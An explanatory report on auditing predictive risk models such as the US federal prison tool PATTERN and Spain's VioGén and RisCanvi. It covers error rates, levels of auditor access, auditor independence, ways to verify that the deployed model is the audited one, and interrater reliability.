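# What third-party audits can verify about predictive risk models, and how often they must be repeated

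## What a predictive risk model is and what it means to audit one

A predictive risk model is a rule or program that turns facts about a case into a score for the chance of a specified future event. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will develop sepsis or die in surgery, and courts and prisons use them to estimate who will be arrested again. Some are machine-learning systems with thousands of inputs, and some fit on a sheet of paper, but they all have the same parts. The inputs are facts such as age or blood pressure, and the weights determine how much each fact counts. Combining the weighted facts gives the score. Someone chooses a threshold, which is the score at which a case gets different treatment, and the result guides a decision such as having a nurse check on a patient or keeping a prisoner longer. The target outcome is the recorded event that the model is supposed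 to predict.

An audit is an attempt to check the claims that people who build and run these models make about them. Some claims are much easier to check than others, so an example helps. PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, is a good one because the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses it on everyone serving a federal sentence, the government publishes the whole scoring table, and a statute requires a new check every year.

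### PATTERN and the law behind it

The *First Step Act of 2018* gave the U.S. Attorney General 210 days to produce a "risk and needs assessment system" for federal prisons. The Act aims to reduce recidivism (a return to crime or custody) by placing prisoners in programs that might help them and rewarding them with an earlier move out of prison. It bases much of the decision about who gets which program, and how large a reward, on a risk rating. The system must classify every prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk, and reassess them using factors that can change while they are in prison.

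The same law requires the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the system each year. The review must include a statistical validation and a comparison of recidivism among prisoners of different demographic groups who have the same classification. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists four such reviews of PATTERN, from January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, at intervals of 11 to 17 months.

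The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, hired the researchers Grant Duwe, Zachary Hamilton and Alex Kigerl in April 2019 to build the tool. According to the institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), they set the weights using the records of 149,269 people who left federal prison in fiscal years 2009 to 2013, then tested the result on 73,701 who left in the following two years. They used boosted regression, which adds up many small prediction rules, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. This method selected the useful items and gave each a coefficient, which the team converted into whole points. On the general scale for men, age had a coefficient of 0.07 per age band, so each younger band adds 7 points.

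The tool has four scales because it predicts two outcomes separately for men and women. General recidivism means any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offenses other than drunk or drugged driving. Violent recidivism means a new arrest for an act of violence in the same period. The scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists 15 items for the current version, 1.3, though no scale uses all of them. Several items cover criminal history, earlier violence, escapes, and whether the current offense is violent or sexual. Others cover conduct in prison, such as disciplinary reports, schooling, drug treatment, and courses completed.

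On the general scale, a hypothetical male prisoner gets 21 points for being 34, 24 for having eight criminal history points, 0 for an untreated drug problem, and minus 2 for a high school diploma. Nothing else affects his score, so his total is 43. That makes him medium risk, since the medium band for men runs from 40 to 54. Completing two qualifying courses would take off 6 points and make him low risk at 37. Turning 41 would also be enough, since it would take off 7 points.

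He needs the low rating because of time credits. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programs. One at minimum or low risk, whose risk has not gone up over two consecutive assessments, earns 5 more, or about 60 extra days over a year. The Bureau grants this extra credit only to people below the medium threshold on both the general and the violent scale. The invented man has 19 points on the violent scale, where medium starts at 25. Prisoners rated medium or high must also petition the warden before the Bureau will apply any of their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The cutoff between low and medium therefore matters far more than the other two.

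A long list of offenses disqualifies people from earning credits. GAO found that the Bureau awards credits for being in "earning status", which a prisoner can keep without attending a program. Credits count toward an earlier transfer to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement, which someone then has to arrange. GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026) reports that the Bureau does not know how many people now in prison could already have moved to a halfway house or home.

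Since August 2021, software has calculated the score at each reassessment from the Federal Bureau of Prisons' records when staff press a button. The Bureau's current policy, *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), lists age, completed programs and incident reports as the usual reasons for a change in risk level. However, GAO counted 48 recidivism-reduction programs and 73 other "productive activities" at the Bureau, and only 11 of these 121 lower the score when completed.

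### Counting right and wrong predictions

Once there is a threshold, a prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose 100 people leave prison and 40 of them have a new arrest within three years. The model had rated 45 of the 100 as higher risk. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Rated lower risk | 10 | 45 | 55 |
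| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the model had rated higher risk (30 of 40, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of people *without* a new arrest whom it had rated higher risk (15 of 60, or 25%). The positive predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk who had a new arrest (30 of 45, or 67%).

The last two are easy to confuse because the same 15 people count as errors in both, but they matter to different people. A prisoner who is going to stay out of trouble cares about the false positive rate, because it is his chance of being rated higher-risk anyway. An official reviewing the higher-risk files needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of those ratings that are correct.

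The positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome. If the same model, which puts 75% of people with a new arrest and 25% of people without one in the higher-risk group, is applied to 400 people of whom 40 have a new arrest, that group will contain 30 of the 40 and 90 of the other 360. Only 30 of its 120 members, or 25%, have a new arrest, even though the model tells people apart as well as before. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Validation* makes the same point with seed corn. If only a tenth of all seeds would have grown, a buying guide that picks a good seed half the time is much better than picking at random.

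PATTERN is an example. Among men who left prison in fiscal year 2019, 46.8% had a general recidivism event within three years and 18.9% had a violent one. The positive predictive value was 68% on the general scale and 32% on the violent scale, so about two in three men above the violence threshold had no new arrest for violence in those three years. The lower base rate explains only part of the difference, since the violent scale also had a higher false positive rate (38% against 29%).

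Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. PATTERN's violent scale for women has a false positive rate of only 7%, but it missed 76% of the women who were later arrested for violence. Which mix of errors to accept is a policy choice that no formula can determine. For PATTERN, the Attorney General made that choice, most recently by resetting the thresholds on both general scales in April 2022.

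### What counts as an audit

People use "audit" for almost any kind of checking. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) cites a recent definition, a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" for a system, and notes that some writers include the auditor's independence in the definition. In this report, a third-party audit is an examination of a model against stated criteria by someone who neither built nor operates it.

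An internal audit can use the same criteria and methods, but the auditor belongs to the organization. Its value depends on how free the auditor is to report bad news. If the product team is checking its own work, Diakopoulos suggests calling it "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. The First Step Act requires the Attorney General to conduct annual audits of how the Bureau of Prisons uses the risk system. These audits are internal because the Bureau is part of the department that the Attorney General runs.

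The Bureau of Justice Assistance defines validation as the process of finding out how well a tool predicts risk. It counts as validation no matter who performs it. The developer usually does it first, by testing the finished model on data held back for that purpose, as PATTERN's team did. An audit can include a validation but doesn't have to. Checking only whether staff scored everyone on time is still an audit, though it doesn't show whether the scores predict anything.

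Certification is a verdict that a model meets some standard, and an audit can supply the evidence for it. The yearly review of PATTERN is weaker than certification because the clause that requires it sets no level of accuracy that the tool must reach. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a model in use, usually by whoever operates it. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office that will monitor compliance with the law. This may prove useful, but it is not an outside audit, because the office will report to the bureau's director.

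### Are the Justice Department's consultants a third party?

Two consultants, Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research institute RTI International, wrote the yearly reviews of PATTERN. The National Institute of Justice hired them in August 2020 and called them independent. They had no part in building the original tool and don't operate it, so by the definition above they started out as a third party. They also acted independently. In their first review they found coding errors serious enough for the department to postpone the revalidation, and in later reports they state openly that the general scales overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones.

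One reason to hesitate is that the National Institute of Justice commissioned PATTERN, pays the people who check it and publishes their findings. The institute also sits in the same department as the Bureau of Prisons, whose research office supplies the data. This alone should not disqualify the reviewers, since companies also pay their own financial auditors, but it means the department decides what the reviewers can examine.

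The other reason is that Hester and Labrecque are to some extent checking the product of their own review when they revalidate today's PATTERN. That review found the coding errors and then re-estimated the weights with corrected data. The National Institute of Justice called the result provisional version 1.3, and the Bureau now uses version 1.3.

A Justice Department library describes *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) as the first external validation of PATTERN. In statistics, an external validation tests a model on people from a different place or time than those whose data were used to build it. The word "external" can mislead because it refers to whose records are used in the test, and a model's own developer can run one.

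In a provision printed in the U.S. Code, Congress also set up an Independent Review Committee of at least six experts, required to help review and validate the system. The committee was to end two years after the system's release. Civil rights groups disputed its independence from the start. The Leadership Conference's *Statement for the Record*, a joint protest with other such groups, argued that only three of the six members chosen by the committee's host, the Hudson Institute, might meet the law's criteria.

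GAO is the most clearly independent of these auditors because it answers to Congress. In a two-year audit under government auditing standards, it visited four prisons and analyzed records on 57,902 people who entered federal facilities between June 2022 and March 2024. About 75% of them had their first risk assessment within the 28 days that Bureau policy allows. GAO checked this process itself, but it relied on the National Institute of Justice's August 2024 revalidation for evidence on whether the scores predict new arrests. The consultants who did that revalidation were less independent than GAO.

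### Reliability, validity and the claims to check

Reliability is the degree to which the same case gets the same score when someone scores it again. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores agree with the outcomes that follow. A model can be reliable without being valid. If a prison used the last digit of each prisoner's register number as his risk score, any two clerks would give him the same score. The score would be perfectly reliable but useless for prediction, because the digit has nothing to do with who gets arrested.

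A risk model predicts less well when its scores depend on who does the scoring. If one clerk gives a man 37 points and another gives him 43, part of the score is noise, and noise cannot predict anything. Congress asked for evidence of both consistent scoring and accurate prediction. Prison staff must regularly demonstrate "interrater reliability", meaning that different staff reach the same result, and the Attorney General must validate the tool statistically.

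To call a model "validated" sounds like making one claim about it. There are at least six, and evidence for one may be no help with the next:

1. The score is reproducible. The same prisoner gets the same points whoever runs the assessment.
2. The score is accurate. It ranks people correctly, and the predicted risks match what happens.
3. It predicts the right outcome. PATTERN predicts arrests, and an arrest is neither a conviction nor a crime.
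4. It is valid for each group, so that 37 points mean the same thing for a Black prisoner as for a white one.
5. It improves decisions. Prisons that use the score do better, by some agreed measure, than they would without it.
6. All this will stay true. The August 2024 revalidation used people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019, before the Bureau had scored anyone with PATTERN.

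## Types of audit and the access each one needs

The number of these six claims an auditor can check depends mostly on what the model's owner provides. An auditor who has only published tables can check very little. Even with the complete source code, an auditor can't tell whether the scores predict anything without records of real people.

### What auditors examine

Diakopoulos distinguishes audits of an organization's governance, of the model itself and of its application. For PATTERN, a governance audit would cover who may change the thresholds and who has to act when someone finds an error. A model audit would compare scores with later arrests. An application audit would examine how prison staff use the tool, as GAO did when it checked whether first assessments were on time. Passing one audit is weak evidence about the others, since a model can rank people well while staff assess them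 too late for the ranking to matter.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a criterion audit, a procedure borrowed from financial auditing. The auditor breaks a law or standard into conditions that evidence can show to be met or unmet. The company submits documents for each condition, and the auditor checks that they are adequate and true, for example by reading message logs or watching an employee redo a calculation. The auditor then publishes a verdict on each condition and an overall pass or fail. The paper's worked example, on New York City's law about hiring software, adds conditions that the law doesn't mention, such as naming someone who is accountable for bias.

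The auditor can test the model directly or verify the company's own tests. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on verification, which costs less when the company has its own audit team. They argue that people who run tests are badly placed to judge how good those tests were. But an auditor who only reviews the company's tests will mostly find the problems that the company looked for. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, and the history of PATTERN supports this. Hester and Labrecque found its coding errors while working with the data themselves, and a check of the developers' paperwork might well have missed them.

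*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, January 2026) presents a framework that puts more weight on how people built the system. It uses "assurance" for an evaluation that covers the process as well as the results, can happen at any stage, and aims to improve the system instead of punishing its owner. The assessor works out who was responsible for what, then interviews people ranging from the organization's leaders to those the system affects. The assessor grades the system against a "maturity matrix", a scoring guide that describes good practice at each stage, and writes a report with recommendations. Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents in a large company and on one that allocates housing assistance for a government agency, and interviewed six experts about it.

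The evidence for interview-based audits is early and does not establish that a good process causes good results. This is a serious gap for a predictive risk model, because a careful team can interview everyone involved, document all its work and still produce a model that fails on next year's prisoners. Interviews are more useful for finding out why a model fails, or whether anyone would notice the failure.

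### An audit as a statistical test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether data are strong enough to overturn a starting assumption. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity *g* that depends on the model, and the model complies if *g* is zero or less. If a rule capped the false positive rate at 30%, *g* would be the model's true false positive rate minus 0.30. The auditor sees only a sample, not the true rate, and has to decide whether the sample is strong enough evidence to overturn the starting assumption.

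Whether a model passes an audit can depend on what the law presumes at the start. In an invented example, an auditor gets the records of 100 people who had no new arrest, 36 of whom the model had rated higher risk. The false positive rate in the sample is 36%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 45%, a range that includes the legal limit. The model passes if the law presumes that it complies, because the auditor can't overturn the presumption, and fails if the law presumes that it doesn't, because the owner hasn't shown otherwise. If the sample had 1,000 people and the same 36% rate, the plausible range would shrink to between 33% and 39%, entirely above the limit, and the model would fail under either presumption.

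Cen and Alur point out that when the law presumes compliance, the owner does best by releasing as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely overturns the presumption. If the law instead presumes noncompliance, the owner wants the auditor to have plenty of data. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on owners, who usually hold all the data. The auditor also has to choose a tolerance, the acceptable chance of overturning the presumption when it is true.

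For PATTERN no such test of accuracy is possible, because the statute gives no figure to put in the place of the 30%.

### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the owner's figures add up, and whether the published error rates differ between groups | Whether the figures are true |
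| Outputs (the scores that real people received) | Who gets high scores, and how often staff overrule them if the records include final decisions | Whether the scores predict anything |
| Queries (the auditor submits cases and sees the scores) | Whether the same facts always give the same score, and how much each fact matters | Accuracy, because an invented person has no later arrests |
| Real inputs with scores and outcomes | Accuracy, overall and for each group, and again for each new year's cases | Whether staff entered the facts correctly, and whether decisions improved |
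| Code and weights | Programming errors, and whether the model works as its documentation describes | Accuracy, unless outcomes come with them |

An auditor who has a model's code may still need other kinds of access listed in this table. PATTERN's whole scoring table is public, so anyone can work out the score of any prisoner, real or invented. In effect, the public has the weights and unlimited queries. But outsiders cannot use these to find out whether people with 43 points get arrested more often than people with 37, because the government holds the individual records. To test this, an auditor needs the records much more than the formula.

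The choice of target outcome is a partial exception to the table. If the records contain convictions as well as arrests, an auditor can check whether the model predicts both. An auditor cannot tell from any of these five kinds of access alone whether the model improves decisions, because that requires comparing them with decisions made without it.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors of machine-learning systems need at least "black-box" access, meaning that they can submit inputs and see the outputs. Companies sometimes offer auditors the training data or a description of the training procedure instead of the finished model. These can be useful. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which ended up promoting angry content, and an auditor who saw the formula could have questioned the weighting. But the same data and procedure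 can produce many different models, so neither shows how the finished one behaves. For predictive risk models, black-box access alone isn't enough to measure accuracy, because the auditor also needs to know the outcomes. An auditor who has the original scores and the outcomes can measure accuracy without submitting any queries.

Auditors have sometimes worked with very little data. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud-detection model for childcare benefits in 2021. The Institute had only the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each gender, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. Researchers who audited the risk tool of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement needed court orders to get individual records.

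### How poor data mislead an auditor

Zaccour and colleagues also measured how incomplete data affect an audit. Acting as the owner, they trained one model to predict which of 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. They trained another on census survey data to predict which of 221,702 low-income people in New York State had public health insurance. Then, acting as the auditor, they tried to measure each model's gap between racial groups. For the recidivism model, this was the difference between Black and white people in the share predicted to reoffend. For the insurance model, it was the average difference in true positive and false positive rates.

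The researchers split the people at random 100 times, each time training the model on 70% of them and auditing it on the other 30%. The complete audit data gave a baseline range for the true racial gap. They then damaged the audit data in various ways and counted how many of the new estimates still fell within that range. Both models had fairly small gaps, so they also created versions with a large gap by reassigning most of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

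| Damage to the auditor's data | Recidivism, small gap | Recidivism, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the people remain | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 1 feature missing | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| 6 features missing | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% of key values missing for one group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of key values missing for one group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
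| Synthetic data (PrivBayes) | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

*Share of the auditor's estimates that stayed within the baseline range, from Zaccour and colleagues.*

An estimate can fall outside the range and still lead to the right verdict. An auditor who measures a 50-point gap as 40 points will still report a large gap. Errors that reverse or erase a finding are more worrying.

A small sample can make an auditor report a gap in the wrong direction, though this is much less likely when the true gap is large. In the recidivism data, the true gap was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people. More than 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000 showed a slight disadvantage for white people instead, as did 25% of those from samples of 500. Even a large dataset can leave small samples once the auditor divides it by race, sex and age.

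Missing features are a problem when the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records, but not when the records already contain the model's original scores. When researchers removed features starting with the least important, the auditor's overall verdict usually stayed the same at first. Once an important feature was gone, large gaps shrank toward zero and could disappear. An auditor without the full list of inputs may never find out that one is missing.

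The researchers deleted values of the five most important features, but only for the disadvantaged group. This made a gap appear where the model had been treating the groups alike, and made large gaps look somewhat smaller. Real records are often less complete for poorer groups, so an auditor should compare the groups' rates of missing data before comparing anything else.

Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, did worst. Owners like it because it contains no real person's file. PrivBayes, a generator designed to protect privacy, produced data in which the groups looked equal whether the real gap was small or large. Three other generators showed a gap but understated it. An owner could therefore hand over synthetic data in good faith, and the auditor would clear a discriminatory model.

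Another way of protecting privacy, called differential privacy, did much better. The owner adds random noise to the counts of right and wrong predictions for each group, and releases only those noisy counts. A number called epsilon sets the amount of noise. At an epsilon of 0.5 a count is off by about 2 people on average, and at 0.05 by about 20. In a sample of 1,000, an error of 2 hardly matters but an error of 20 does, though 20 is tolerable in samples above 5,000. The drawback is that the auditor can only answer questions using the counts the owner agreed to release. For example, the auditor can't check calibration, because counts of right and wrong predictions don't include the scores.

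Finally, the researchers considered an owner who refuses to share the model or its predictions. The auditor knows the type of model and how the owner configured it, trains a copy on part of the audit data, and tests the copy on the rest. With complete data, this worked about as well as testing the real model on the same number of people, but training the copy required additional data. For the recidivism model, the auditor needed about 160% more people to get 90% of the estimates into the baseline range. Audits of copies were also more sensitive to missing data. When 1% of the key values were missing for one group, an average of 25% of the estimates stayed in the range, compared with about 72% for the real model.

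If anything, these results are optimistic, because the researchers chose one of the simplest tasks in auditing, knew everyone's race and outcome, and studied each kind of damage separately. They expect data with several of these kinds of damage to be unusable.

### Audits without the owner's cooperation

Some owners share nothing with auditors. Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by her partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting score determines how much protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes what Eticas, the Spanish auditing organization that published it, calls an adversarial audit. Eticas contacted the interior ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It offered to do a confidential internal audit for free. The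 ministry received the idea well but never took it up, so Eticas spent seven months on an outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence.

Without access to VioGén's code or data, Eticas studied published research and official documents and interviewed lawyers, support groups and women who had gone through the system. It found that most studies of VioGén came from people who had helped to develop it or had ties to the ministry or police. It also cited a 2014 figure that officers leave the automatic score unchanged 95% of the time, although the score is supposed to be a recommendation. According to the summary in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén, and 35% of women knew their risk score. Interviews like these can show that problems exist, but not how common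 they are among all the women whom police have scored. Eticas writes that its outside tools did not allow it to be conclusive.

*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried in The Star, reports on a judicial review of 98 killings of women. VioGén had scored 55 of the 98 women as negligible or low risk. Officials also confirmed that police accept about 95% of the scores.

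The 55 deaths are terrible, but they don't show that the scores are wrong, because the number of women at each risk level is missing. Suppose that police had rated 80% of all women as low or negligible risk. Then 55 of the deaths came from four-fifths of the women and 43 from the other fifth, which would make the higher-rated women about three times as likely to be killed. VioGén would be ranking women correctly and still missing more than half of the deaths. Only the ministry has the figures to settle this. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that it has rarely given academics access to the data, and that nobody has independently audited the algorithm. (The BBC evidently means an audit with access.)

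The government eventually changed the system. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the overhaul followed questions about VioGén's effectiveness. According to Spain in English (2025), the ministry called it a scheduled update and credited the system with helping overstretched police and reducing repeat violence. The new version drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to enter more detail about the victim. Outside pressure may have prompted the change, but the ministry has not said so.

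RisCanvi, used in Catalan prisons since 2009, allows a better comparison because two organizations audited it with different access. It rates prisoners on 43 factors, and the rating goes into the report that a judge reads before deciding on parole. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* presents a reverse-engineering audit carried out with a partner organization, Irídia. Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* that Eticas interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analyzed data on 3,600 people released in 2015, the only public dataset it could find. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable and failed to standardize decisions, and that many of the staff who use it don't trust it.

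The Spanish firm Dribia had data from the Catalan justice ministry for 2015 to 2020. It found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But it also found that RisCanvi failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend, and underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. Dribia recommended replacing the system, or at least evaluating the current models.

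Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the team that developed RisCanvi, replied that it reduces errors in release decisions and has changed substantially since 2015. Since 2016 it has distinguished between types of reoffending, and he believes it wrongly classes fewer people as reoffenders as a result. This is a fair objection to Eticas's statistics, though less so to its interviews. The authorities could have answered it by publishing newer data. The justice department had not replied to Desmarais by the time of publication. The two audits don't really contradict each other. Eticas learned that staff were confused about how the system reaches its ratings, which no dataset would have shown. Dribia identified the groups for which the predictions fail, and Eticas could hardly have done that with the data it had.

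### Is the audited model the one in use?

An owner who cooperates can still mislead an auditor. The test interface might run a more lenient version of the model than the one in daily use, or the owner might pass the audit in March and install a new model in April. This can happen by accident, as when a company forgets that its test server has an old version. Black-box results show how a system would behave in practice only if the auditor is querying the system in use. Cen and Alur write that such results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior, but they list protection against manipulation as future work.

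Some simple precautions help an auditor check that the model in use is the one that was audited. Before the audit, the owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The software can then log every real score with its inputs, the date and the hash. Later the auditor picks logged cases at random, runs them through the audited version and compares the scores. If even 1% of the logged scores differ from the audited model's, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The owner keeps the log and could falsify it, so the auditor should compare some entries with copies that the owner doesn't control. These checks are easy with PATTERN, because anyone who has a prisoner's file can add up the points by hand and see whether the Bureau's software got the same total.

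An owner who knows the test cases in advance can adjust the model to do well on them. The auditor can prevent this by waiting until the owner has finalized the model, then selecting the cases with a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, build on this idea in a paper from September 2026. Their auditor doesn't trust the owner's figures and can't afford to recompute them all. In an interactive proof, a checker with few resources questions a powerful party in such a way that a false claim will probably come to light. The simplest version works like this:

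1. The owner claims that the model is wrong in 20% of cases.
2. The auditor selects 10,000 cases. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports for each one whether the prediction was right.
3. The auditor checks that the reported errors come to about 20%.
4. The auditor picks 300 of the 10,000 at random and evaluates them independently.

If the model was really wrong in 21% of these cases, the owner must have lied about at least 100 of them to bring the reported rate down to 20%. That is 1% of the answers, so by the same arithmetic as before, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one lie. An auditor working alone would have to evaluate roughly 10,000 cases to measure the error rate to within one point. In general, to detect a discrepancy of size *g*, the owner's work grows in proportion to 1/*g*² and the auditor's only in proportion to 1/*g*. Couteau and colleagues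 prove that this is essentially the best possible. They also give a version that allows the owner and auditor to sometimes judge the same output differently, which works if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement between them.

The method reduces the number of evaluations the auditor has to do, but not the number of real cases the auditor has to collect. Couteau and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reduce the number of cases unless the rate being measured is close to 0 or 100%. For a recidivism tool, the auditor would still have to draw 10,000 released prisoners, but could let the owner look up their arrests and then check a few hundred of them. The method reduces the auditor's work more when the cases are artificial and come from a public generator. The auditor then needs only a few hundred cases, and a lottery result can determine the whole test set, so any number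 of auditors can reuse the owner's work.

An interactive proof does not show that the audited model is the deployed one, so the hash and the logs are still necessary. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed, and say that an owner who changes it after learning the test cases "falls outside the framework". Any update to the model also requires a new proof.

A proof on artificial cases also doesn't show how the model performs on real people. If no event is more than 2 percentage points more likely in one population than in the other, the overall error rate can still differ by up to 2 points. For a group that makes up 10% of the artificial population, the bound is 50 points, which is too wide to be useful. The proof doesn't measure how much the populations differ, so someone has to establish that separately. And if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what people care about,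 the error rate can be proven correct and still not show how well the model predicts what matters to them.

### Who pays the auditor

People use "third-party" for different degrees of independence. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors whom the audited organization did not hire, and call the hired ones "external". Lam and colleagues allow the company to pay the auditor if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

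Critics worry that a paid audit can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that provide cover for bad practices by giving false assurance. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times in the same period.

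Lam and colleagues describe how this can happen without fraud. A company can look for the auditor most likely to approve its system, which accountants call opinion shopping. Auditors who set themselves strict rules then lose customers to those who don't. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for a company that sells such audits, so they have an interest in there being more of them. Their statement that little or nothing prevents auditors from making audits easy to pass is more believable because it is bad for their business.

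Lam and colleagues reply that financial auditing had the same problem and developed rules against it. Governments can forbid auditors to sell other services to the same client, make them liable for false assurances, or choose the auditor themselves. Lam and colleagues also want the criteria and the verdict to be public, so that outsiders can spot a lenient audit.

Auditors can criticize the organization that pays them, as the reviews of PATTERN showed. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors published a scathing report two years later. But the company did not have to act on it, and its chief operating officer said that Facebook would not make every change the auditors called for. Civil rights groups were skeptical for this reason, not because they thought the auditors had been too lenient.

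*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing" and that external audits need standards that industry can't credibly write for itself. It proposes a permanent board to maintain the standards, like those in accounting and aviation, because fixed rules go out of date as AI systems change. This reason applies more to chatbots than to a points table like PATTERN, which changes slowly. A board could also make it harder for companies to pick the easiest auditor. Someone with legal authority would still have to decide what happens to a model that fails an audit.

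## Reliability: whether the same person would get the same score

The first of the six claims behind the word "validated" is that the score is reproducible. To check it, an auditor has to answer four separate questions:

1. Would two assessors enter the same facts about the same person?
2. Would the person get the same score again if nothing relevant had changed?
3. Does the software compute the formula that somebody approved?
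4. Would another model that is just as accurate have scored the person differently?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Staff can enter every fact correctly into software that has the wrong weights, and software with no errors can run a formula that would have been different if the training data had changed slightly.

### Agreement between assessors

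The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two assessors rate alike. It makes them look better than they are, because two people who were guessing would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two nurses each sort the same 100 patients into high and low risk. Each rates 50 as high risk, and they agree on 80 patients. If each had picked 50 at random, they would both have chosen "high" for about 25 patients and "low" for another 25, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With only 100 patients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.76.

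The correction for chance agreement matters most when a rating is rare. If two nurses each rate 10 of 100 patients as high risk and never choose the same one, they still agree on the 80 that neither chose. But chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.1.

Doctors use the Wells score to estimate how likely it is that a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. One item asks whether any other diagnosis is less likely than an embolism, which is a matter of opinion. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, of only 0.38 and 0.47 for the whole score and 0.50 for this item.

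Even items that look factual can vary with who records them. In another of their examples, 40 clinicians in 19 hospitals recorded whether women with ovarian tumors were using hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from 0 to about 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that the clinicians differed in how thoroughly they had asked and in what they counted as hormonal therapy.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe eight radiologists who judged from 100 scans whether liver cancer had invaded small blood vessels. The kappa for their agreement was 0.24. Their accuracy also varied, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

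Software can fill in the form instead, but only with facts in the records. In *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, two reviewers checked a program's scores against patients' charts. They gave every patient the three points for the doctor's opinion, so the check couldn't show whether doctors would agree on this item, the most subjective one.

Staff in federal prisons scored PATTERN by hand until August 2021. The Bureau of Prisons' research office wrote a program to calculate risk levels from the Bureau's records, and compared the results with the levels staff had recorded for everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. The two levels differed for more than 20% of people, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), so more than 26,000 of about 130,000 prisoners had a doubtful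 rating. If staff assigned each of the four levels about as often as the program did, kappa was about 0.7 at best, which is better than doctors managed with the Wells score.

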